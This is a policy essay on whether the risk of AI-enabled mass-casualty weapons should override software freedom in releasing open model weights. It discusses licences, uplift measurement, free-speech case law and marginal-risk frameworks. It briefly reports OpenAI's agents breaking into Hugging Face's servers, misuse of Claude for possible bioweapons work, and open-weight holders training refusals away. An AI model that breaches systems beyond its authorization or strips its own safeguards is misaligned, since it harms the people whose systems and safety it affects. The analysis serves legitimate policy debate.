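# When the Risk of AI-Enabled Weapons Should Override Software Freedom and Commercial Interests in Open Release

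## What open release gives away and what counts as help with a weapon

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others release what is called an open-weight model by posting the weights online for anyone to download. This practice grew out of a decades-old tradition of sharing software, and it has brought capable AI to universities, companies and governments that could not have paid to train a model themselves. It has also caused a dispute that ordinary software seldom did, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a biological, chemical or other weapon able to kill large numbers of people.

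### What a downloaded model allows

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary external drive. Running it is harder and takes a cluster of specialised processors, bought or rented. Meta's smaller Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

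With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore refuse a request, keep a record of it, close the account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. A model that outsiders can reach only in this way is a closed model, though there are degrees of closure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes a range from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers do some further training.

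Someone who has downloaded the weights can do much more than this. They can run the model with no outside connection, which suits a hospital that may not send patient records to another company's servers. They can also train it further on data they choose (fine-tuning), study its inner workings, edit the weights directly, and give copies to other people. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares an open-weight model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". CBS News also reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. It did so because the safeguards on the closed models Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as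 an attempted attack.

### Open weights, open source and the four freedoms

Companies and newspapers often call all such models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. A developer must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and detailed information about the training data, all on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the result. The data themselves may stay private where the law or personal privacy demands it, as with medical records, provided that the developer describes them in detail. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo from the research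 institute AI2 and Google's T5 passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed even though both can be downloaded.

These requirements adapt an older idea. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that the users of a program must have:

- to run it for any purpose
- to study it and change it
- to pass on copies
- to pass on changed copies

The user's purpose is the one that matters, and the user need not tell the developer or anyone else what it is. The Free Software Foundation classes a program as nonfree if its licence forbids commercial use or denies any of the four freedoms to some users. Under its definition, code that rejects certain inputs does not violate the freedom to run a program, because users may remove that code. By the same reasoning, an AI model that refuses dangerous requests can respect the four freedoms only if anyone may remove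 the refusals.

Licences for open-weight models differ in how much of this they grant. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* contrasts the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose permissive licences let anyone host its models and charge for them, with Meta, which requires any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to Muse Spark Open. The Kimi K3 licence is close to Meta's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* grants everyone free permission to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model. A business that sells access to language models must first reach an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither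 condition applies to use inside an organisation. Willison notes that the 2025 licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only the naming rule, and he credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

K3 is nonfree by the Foundation's test because some users must ask permission. This hardly matters for weapons, because the two conditions protect Moonshot's income and reputation, and the only limit on what the model may be used for is a requirement to obey the law. Stricter wording would probably not help much. Meta's licence for its earlier Llama models forbade military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence will not deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. The danger depends on whether people can download the weights, whatever the licence terms.

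### A decision that nobody can reverse

A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. But copies survive on private drives and other sites, where a determined person can still get them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can change it for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a better version, and a person who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch.

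Wrongly withholding weights is easier to correct than wrongly releasing them, because the developer can still publish them later. Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, where the developer can keep learning after launch. The fact that withholding is easier to reverse does not settle whether to release. Defenders of free software value permanence, and so does the Foundation, which does not consider a licence free if the developer can revoke it from users who have done nothing wrong.

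Publishing the weights also lets users run the model without the developer's safeguards. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. Trained refusals come with the weights, but the holder can train them away, which Bengio and colleagues find much easier than with a closed model. Microsoft and NVIDIA have both urged governments not to ban open weights, but in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights.

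Anthropic's experience with a closed model illustrates what a developer loses by releasing weights openly. In 2026 the company disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts and strengthened its safeguards, which CBS News attributes in part to Claude running on a system the company oversees. A publisher of open weights might never have learned of the misuse. Such a publisher can still control what the model learns before release by leaving material out of its training data, a practice called data filtering. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

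### Weapons uplift

Libraries and search engines also contain facts that a weapon-maker could use, so a dangerous answer from a model does not by itself show that the model is dangerous. One has to compare how a person would do with the model and how the same person would do with the best tools otherwise available. Weapons uplift is the difference:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

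P stands for probability, and success means making or using the weapon. The second term matters a lot. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", so a model that only repeats a textbook would not reach it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into an experiment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All the participants lack expertise in the field. One group makes its plans with an ordinary search engine, another with the model, and a third spends a day with the search engine and then a day with the model. The measures include the probability that a plan would succeed. Nobody carries out the plans, so the probabilities with and without the model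 are both estimates.

The subtraction can also be applied to a whole society. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer estimates the existing risk from how much time a harmful project would take and how many novices would be willing to spend it, then estimates the risk with the model deployed and its safeguards working, and takes the difference. Unlike the formula for one person, this method accounts for the possibility that a model might hardly improve anyone's odds and still add risk by making the attempt easy enough that more people try. For an open release, the second estimate should assume that some people will strip the refusals, since anyone who holds the weights can do so.

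Other researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same facts. Suppose an untrained person has one chance in a million of building a certain weapon with books and a search engine, and ten chances in a million with a model. The difference is nine in a million, but the ratio is ten, so a journalist could truthfully report that the model makes success ten times as likely.

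Help can most easily multiply the chance of success many times over when that chance starts out tiny, which usually means among novices. An expert who would succeed one time in five without help can gain at most a factor of five, even from a perfect assistant. But a small absolute increase in the chance of success can still matter, depending on how many people would try and how many would die if one of them succeeded.

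### What stands in an attacker's way

A model can supply knowledge and coach a person through unfamiliar work, but not supply materials or equipment. How much it could help an attacker therefore depends on which of these the attacker lacks.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium come from large industrial plants that governments own or watch closely, while the bomb's basic principles have been public for decades. Better advice does little for a small group that can't get the material. Chemical weapons are easier to make, but they still require regulated ingredients and equipment to produce and handle poison in quantity, and the harm grows roughly with the amount. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

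Cyberattacks need no special materials, only computers, skill and time, and a model can do the work itself. TechInformed reports that government evaluators from the United States and the United Kingdom gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated and deliberately vulnerable company network, and that in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A definition of uplift based on giving a person advice doesn't fit this case well. However, cyberattacks usually kill only indirectly, such as by shutting down a hospital, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

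Biology is at the centre of the debate because an attacker is likely to lack knowledge and laboratory skill, and these make up a larger share of the barrier than they do for other weapons. A biological weapon does not require an industrial plant, and a contagious agent spreads by itself, so the harm need not be in proportion to the amount of material used. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, the practical sense that people normally pick up only at the bench, and Bengio and colleagues report that models can now supply some of it. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Some experts answer that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures still stop most beginners. Much of the policy argument depends on whether they are right, and the evidence is mixed.

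### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies are now the main source of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. People's Daily cites a government figure of more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open models but does not explain how it was calculated. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Metro Libre reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, compared with 66.4% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5, though the best closed models remain some months ahead overall.

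American and European developers publish weights too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer open-weight models alongside their closed ones, and the French company Mistral has released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October but keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

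In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Such disagreements raise the question of when the help a model could give someone building a mass-casualty weapon justifies withholding or restricting its weights, and who should decide. Defenders of software freedom hold that this risk should not override it, and that governments should act against people who make weapons and leave everyone else free to run, study, change and share the software. Advocates of a marginal-risk test would restrict a release only on evidence that it adds materially to the danger that other models, the internet and books already pose. Advocates of a capability threshold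 would withhold the weights of any model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

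## The case that software freedom should not yield

The view that weapons risk should not override software freedom rests on arguments older than today's AI. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, started the free-software movement in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation two years later. He wanted users to control the programs they depend on, and he worked out early why he would not make exceptions for bad users. In the United States, defenders of open release can also make the legal argument that publishing code is a form of speech.

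### Control over the program

In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* (2015), Stallman starts from the idea that freedom means control over one's own life. People do much of what they do through programs, so a person who doesn't control a program doesn't fully control the activity it's used for. If users don't control the program, its developer does, and so has power over them. Stallman considers this power unjust even when the developer behaves well, and he expects it to tempt many developers to behave badly. His examples include a back door in Amazon's Kindle that can erase a reader's books, and Microsoft's showing Windows bugs to the National Security Agency before fixing them.

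The four freedoms are his remedy. The freedoms to run and change a program give each user control over their own copy. Most people cannot program, but the freedoms to pass on copies and changed versions let them rely on others who can.

Stallman objects to hosted services for the same reason, since the operator decides how to do the work and may have to hand the user's data to the state. His objection conflicts with the usual safety case for closed models, because the refusals, logs and account bans that hinder a weapon-maker also let a company control what its customers do. In *Your digital life isn't yours*, an article for the Foundation, Self (2025) extends the worry to machine learning in general, which filters job applications and may decide who gets a loan.

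Of the four freedoms, the freedom to run a program for any purpose bears most directly on weapons. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), compares software to a pen and argues that the pen's maker should not have the power to control what people write with it, even if they write an order to torture a dissident. The programmer DeVault, in *Copyleft licenses are not “restrictive”*, accepts the consequence for weapons, noting that free licences allow people to use the software in a nuclear weapons programme.

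The open-source movement, which puts more weight on practical benefits than on liberty, has the same rule. Clause 6 of the Open Source Definition says that a licence may not restrict anyone from using a program in a particular "field of endeavor". Its two examples are business and genetic research, and the second has gained significance now that the debate centres on biology. The Open Source AI Definition of 2024 applies the same rule to AI models.

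The Foundation has been slower to settle its own position on AI. In *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), the Foundation's executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, called their criteria a work in progress and said they were not experts in machine learning. The criteria are stricter than the Open Source Initiative's on one point, because the Foundation won't count a model as free if its training data are nonfree, according to a post on the Initiative's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*.

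In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic and other developers who train on large internet datasets to release their trained models, training configurations and source code to users under a free licence, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026). The request arose from a copyright dispute over a work whose licence requires anything derived from it to stay free. If Anthropic agreed, anyone could download some of the most capable models in the world.

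### Why Stallman makes no exceptions

The obvious compromise is an otherwise free licence that prohibits building weapons. In his 2012 essay, Stallman gives three arguments against such conditions.

First, such a condition adds nothing where the law already forbids the act. Fraud is a crime whatever licence covers the program used to commit it, and so is making a biological weapon in nearly every country.

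Secondly, a licence cannot restrain a government, because enforcing it depends on that government's own courts. Stallman notes that when torture victims sued the United States, courts dismissed the cases on national security grounds, and he expects that a developer who sued over a licence would fare no better. A state with a secret weapons programme would presumably ignore the licence too.

His third argument is that allowing some exceptions would lead to many more. People disagree about which uses are wrong, and many developers would write their own views into their licences if they could. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence that forbade using software to cause pain to animals with a backbone. Stallman, who supports medical experiments on animals, would not want PETA to succeed. He also imagines a program whose licence allows processing any vegetable except spinach. Since a working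 system combines hundreds of programs, users would have to check every licence before starting a task, and he thinks most would give up and return to proprietary software. On his website jxself, Self asks who would define the "bad guy", and compares a developer who bans certain users to a road builder who decides who may use the highway.

The first two arguments apply to weapons with full force. The third is weaker, because people disagree about meat and spinach but almost nobody defends the release of a plague. An exception for mass-casualty weapons need not lead to restrictions on such disputed matters. Stallman can reply that even a narrow exception would be useless, for the reasons he has already given. All three arguments, however, are about licences. They show that a developer can't prevent misuse by adding a sentence to the terms, but they leave open whether keeping the weights from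 the public would help.

In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argued that restricting open models would threaten innovation and liberty more than the models currently threaten security. Open models cost less, users can adapt them, and they help small firms compete. They also make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. The July 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft (2026) published on its website, likewise refers to giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on.

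Cato illustrates its case with the break-in at Hugging Face, but blames Claude for an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out. The correct account supports Cato better, because Claude's safeguards hampered Hugging Face's investigation. Cato is less convincing when it rejects as misguided the view that open models are more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones. It concentrates on cybersecurity and Chinese models, and does not address the two differences that matter most for biological weapons: users can strip out an open model's refusals, and nobody can recall its weights.

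### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some programmers in the free software movement find it hard to accept its neutrality about how software is used. Copyleft requires anyone who redistributes a program to pass on the same freedoms. The developer who blogs as mjg59 (2019) pointed out that copyleft stops your neighbour from denying others the freedom to share your code, but not from using the code to take away freedoms unrelated to software. He expected that people who minded this would try to fix it through licences.

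In 2006 the developers of GPU, a small program that pooled the computing power of many PCs, added a "no military use" clause to the GNU General Public License, the Foundation's best-known licence. That licence forbids adding restrictions when passing on code, so the clause made GPU legally incompatible with most other free software. Stallman also opposes such clauses on principle. He condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back, and he has supported efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software because they can check it for back doors.

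AI developers took up the idea on a much larger scale. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people download, change and share a model but prohibit certain uses, typically including weapons, discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and some kinds of medical decision. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) counts Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many DeepSeek models among those with restrictions on use, and reports that a French government centre of expertise prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. These lists give Stallman's third argument some support, because developers who began to write exceptions prohibited many uses besides weapons.

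In April 2026 the Foundation declared these licences nonfree and unethical. It complained, as quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*, that a developer could adopt one without releasing the training data or source code, and so keep power over users while appearing responsible. It also said that denying people a program prevents them from using it for the common good. To reduce social injustice, it instead proposed public support for tools that respect freedom, strong copyleft licences, and organisations with the resources to enforce them. These may well be better answers to unfair hiring software than a list of prohibited uses, but they would do nothing to stop someone trying to start an epidemic.

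Lawyers and technical writers less committed to the four freedoms also have doubts. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, read the licence that the research collaboration BigScience helped to write in 2022 and could not tell how far it was meant for pursuing unethical users and how far for expressing concern about them. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, part of a handbook for researchers, predicts that lawsuits will fall on institutions small enough for a claim to hurt or rich enough to pay a settlement. It also warns that some companies might enforce the terms with technical locks, which could let a manufacturer remotely disable a gene-sequencing machine, perhaps in a poor country that needs it for public health.

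The main security problem with a licence is that it is enforced through a lawsuit, so somebody must first notice the misuse and identify the user. A developer cannot see what a person does with a model at home on a disconnected computer. If the user is a foreign army, as in the allegations about Llama, identifying it may not help, because no court available to the developer could stop it. Use restrictions probably do influence companies, which have reputations and assets to lose, but companies that heed their licences account for hardly any of the risk of mass-casualty weapons. *New Tools are Needed* calls for more research on how well the restrictions work, and it would be useful to know how far commercial users comply.

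### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American government would need legal authority to stop a release, and any law granting it would have to survive the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. When a federal agency asked for comments on open-weight models in 2024, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power over the models' publication and use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), advised that the government might have to tailor its measures to satisfy the amendment. The extent of the protection depends on a line of cases about computer code and dangerous instructions, none of which concerned model weights.

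Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and a computer can run it only after another program translates it into object code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers used source code to state their hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work. The judges expressed no opinion on object code. They later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but Lawfare recounts that the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

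In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor's challenge to the same export rules, another appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court didn't strike down the rules, but told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a law may burden speech if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary.

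These rulings protect the code that trains a model much better than they protect the resulting weights. Stallman's 2015 essay describes a program's executable form as numbers that a computer runs efficiently and a person can hardly understand, and the description fits a file of weights very well. Researchers study and exchange weights, but nobody can read an argument in them as a cryptographer could in Bernstein's program. A government could restrict only the weights and leave the code and the scientific paper alone.

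The best of these precedents for weights is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court presumed that programmers can speak to one another in object code as well as source code. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban applied to what the code could make a computer do, which the court did not regard as speech.

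**Dangerous instructions.** In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive* a federal judge blocked the article before publication, which American courts hardly ever do. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would seriously damage the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the order.

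The judge's reasoning about irreversible harm applies to model weights at least as well as to an article. But the government in that case relied on a statute about nuclear secrets and could point to particular passages. The weights of a general-purpose model contain no passage to delete, and nearly all of the model's uses are lawful. The case is also harder to rely on because the information became public within the year anyway.

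*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the precedent most hostile to publishers, but it is less relevant than it first appears. A man murdered three people with the help of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher. An appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the suit. However, the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer who posts a general-purpose model has no such intent. The ruling might apply to someone who fine-tuned a model for making weapons and advertised it to would-be killers. Even then, it would only allow damages after the murders, which is a poor remedy when thousands may be dead.

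**Printable guns.** The closest parallel to weights is a computer file that a machine can turn into a weapon. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol that the police cannot trace. It first sued the State Department, and a federal appeals court refused to suspend the government's restrictions while the case went on. The Cato Institute objected that the judges had weighed the interests at stake wrongly. CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear that dispute.

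New Jersey then made it a crime in 2018 to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that may be used to print a gun. The company sued again and lost in February 2026. Writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while code can make something happen without expressing anything. She noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so would be a very instructive way to teach somebody how.

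Judge Krause told courts to consider five things, a test that *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal comment, treats as an important contribution to the law. No court has to read them this way, but here is how they might apply to weights:

| What the court considers | How it might apply to weights |
|---|---|
| The technical nature of the code | Closer to object code than to source code, since people cannot read the numbers |
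| How people use it | They load it into other software and run it, though some researchers examine or edit it |
| Who communicates with whom | Mostly a developer with a machine, and sometimes one researcher with another |
| Its purpose | To produce answers and carry out tasks |
| What it communicates | Very little in itself, but the model's answers are full of information and ideas |

The last row gives defenders of open release their strongest argument. They could argue that a model is more like an encyclopedia than an engine, and that banning the weights bans what people could learn from them. This argument is serious for a model that writes essays and explains science, but weaker for one that runs laboratory software or breaks into computers, because that model can act without anyone reading its output.

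The decision against Defense Distributed was narrow. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what the various files did or communicated, and the company had turned down a chance to amend the complaint. As Josh C points out in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the court did not rule that all gun files lack protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) found some good news for technology companies in the decision, since the court agreed that the Constitution can protect code.

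In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. They want courts to treat any code that communicates as speech, and to consider what it does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. Under Krause's approach, the publisher must first show that the code is expressive before the government has to justify anything. Blackman and Flores also stress that gun files do nothing by themselves, and that printing a gun takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgment. The same could be said of weights, which do nothing until somebody loads them. However, the court in *Corley* had already held that a moment of human action does not turn a functional program into speech.

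A federal court in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks, according to the petition. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and that the justices have not decided whether to take the case. If they took it and Defense Distributed won, publishers of weights would gain less than they might hope. The government would have to justify a restriction, but preventing mass death is as strong a reason as it could offer, so the argument would move to whether the restriction was broader than necessary.

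Even some people who want constitutional protection for AI doubt that the slogan "code is speech" will secure it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers the First Amendment the source of the most important legal questions in AI but wants to move beyond the slogan (quoted in Zvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats the status of weights as a separate question. Under existing case law, a law that restricted only weights with a demonstrated ability to help build weapons would have a fair chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, while a law that restricted research papers or training code would have a much smaller chance.

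### Declining to publish and being forbidden to

The free-software principle does not require anyone to release software. In a 2015 essay, Stallman wrote that choosing not to distribute a program "does not mistreat anyone". In his view, a programmer who keeps a program private misses an opportunity to do good but does no wrong. When he says that all software must be free, he means that every copy a developer distributes must come with the four freedoms. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it private would not violate this principle.

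He also leaves developers free to decide what a program can do. According to the 2012 essay, they have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. A developer who leaves hazardous biology out of a model's training data is making that kind of choice.

Stallman would object to keeping the weights and selling access, as most developers of closed models do. In his terms they wrong their customers by doing the customers' computing on a company server. Staged release is also difficult to reconcile with the four freedoms. If a developer first gives the weights to fifty vetted laboratories under a free licence, any of them may post the weights online the next day. A licence that forbids this makes the software nonfree. A developer who accepts the whole philosophy can therefore keep a model entirely private or give it away completely, with almost nothing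 in between. This is a drawback for safety, because outsiders need the intermediate arrangements to find problems before the weights are public.

A government ban raises different objections. It overrides developers who have judged a release safe, and it may also apply to people who already have a copy and want to share it. It can protect established companies from competition, and it gives officials power over information that they could use for other ends. These are good reasons to distrust a ban, but they come more from liberal politics and constitutional law than from the four freedoms. The Free Software Foundation accepts that developers cannot override export controls, and asks only that they not write such controls into their licences. Stallman likewise says a free licence does not exempt anyone from the law.

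Critics of the movement could borrow one of its own principles. The Foundation refuses to recognise a "freedom" to choose any licence one likes for one's own software, which the GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* calls a form of power. *Against Software Tyranny*, from the Foundation's Latin American sister organisation, FSFLA, quotes the distinction in full, defining freedom as being able to make decisions that mainly affect oneself and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more. By that definition, a hospital that runs a model on its own patients' records is exercising freedom, but publishing weights that could help a stranger start an epidemic looks more like power, because the developer's decision affects a great many people who have no say in it.

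A defender would reply that the stranger decides to kill, and that the law should punish the stranger. For most crimes that is right. A free society does not hold the makers of pens, compilers or cars responsible for what their customers do, and the police can usually catch an offender before the damage spreads far. The argument is less persuasive for a contagious weapon, because punishment comes after the deaths and may not deter somebody who expects to die in the attack. The police can still arrest people preparing an attack, and suppliers can refuse to sell them what they need, but both depend on someone noticing in time.

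## The case for restricting only when a release adds risk

Some defenders of open release accept that a government may one day have to block a release. They hold that openness should be the default, and that anyone who wants a restriction must first show that the release would add to the danger. Unlike Stallman's argument, which is about what developers owe their users, theirs is about consequences, so evidence such as a study of bioterrorism could refute it.

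### Six steps for judging a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed version of the test. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and research groups, though a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about the danger. Some people were alarmed that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, while others were reassured because the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues asked both sides to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds, and adapted a method from computer security for doing so.

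They tried the method on seven published studies of misuse. One of these, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, considered a person without training who uses an open-weight model to obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The six steps apply to that scenario as follows:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone beginner and a state laboratory need different kinds of help, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Gopal and colleagues did this step clearly.
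2. Estimate the existing risk. How likely is it that such a person would succeed without an open model? The 2023 study did not say.
3. Examine the existing defences. Few people can assemble a virus, and many people are immune to pathogens from the past. The study mentioned both, but not the controls on buying raw materials and machines that make DNA.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. This means comparing the attacker who has the open model with the same attacker using the internet, or using a closed model whose refusals can sometimes be tricked. The study made neither comparison.
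5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defences can improve in response to a threat, for example if DNA suppliers check more of their orders. Gopal and colleagues suggested legal liability and insurance but gave no evidence that these would work.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. If a future model could help create a new pathogen, the added risk would be higher. If the internet would serve the attacker just as well, it would be lower. The study examined neither possibility.

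The fourth step applies the uplift comparison to a release. The other steps cover obstacles that better knowledge may not remove, such as getting the materials. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave would-be attackers no significantly better access to information than the internet did. They suggested that it might be better to intervene further along the path to a weapon. However, the models in those studies are now far out of date.

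Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies incomplete, though not necessarily wrong, because none showed by itself that open models had increased the risk. Their method does not always support release. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models had added considerable risk and that defending against it would be hard. They rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks doubtful now that an open-weight model has completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Because they stated the assumption, readers can tell which part of the analysis to redo.

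They also acknowledged that the framework is not a complete rule for release decisions. It gives no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

The framework doesn't assign the burden of proof either. An analyst might work through all six steps for a new model and find too little evidence to estimate the added risk. The decision would then depend on whether a release must be shown to be dangerous before it is blocked or shown to be safe before it is allowed. Kapoor and colleagues lean towards allowing release in such cases. They advise governments to fund independent research, and to consider further measures once it has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant added risk. They would accept heavy compliance burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. This preference for openness is separate from the framework, and people who reject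 it can still use the six steps.

### The American decision to monitor

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which collected the public comments on free speech and other issues, wrote the report. In July 2024, it recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

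NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three approaches: restricting weights, promoting openness, or monitoring while building the capacity to respond. NTIA chose the third because the evidence on marginal risk was too limited to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It acknowledged that limiting access to models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to design and produce. It also said that the protections available to closed models might prove significant, though little was known about how different safeguards compared.

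NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes that officials monitor each risk by choosing indicators, setting a threshold for each, and preparing a list of possible responses. An indicator could be a model's capability or an outside condition, such as how easily people can get a particular material. Officials would consider acting when an indicator reached its threshold. Restricting weights "should require significant evidence of risk", and the added risks would have to substantially outweigh the added benefits. If the danger was a physical object, restricting the materials might be better than restricting the weights. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

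President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models. Attitudes in Washington changed after Moonshot released Kimi K3 a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) cites reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it might sanction their developers for stealing intellectual property. But the administration was divided, and White House adviser David Sacks publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

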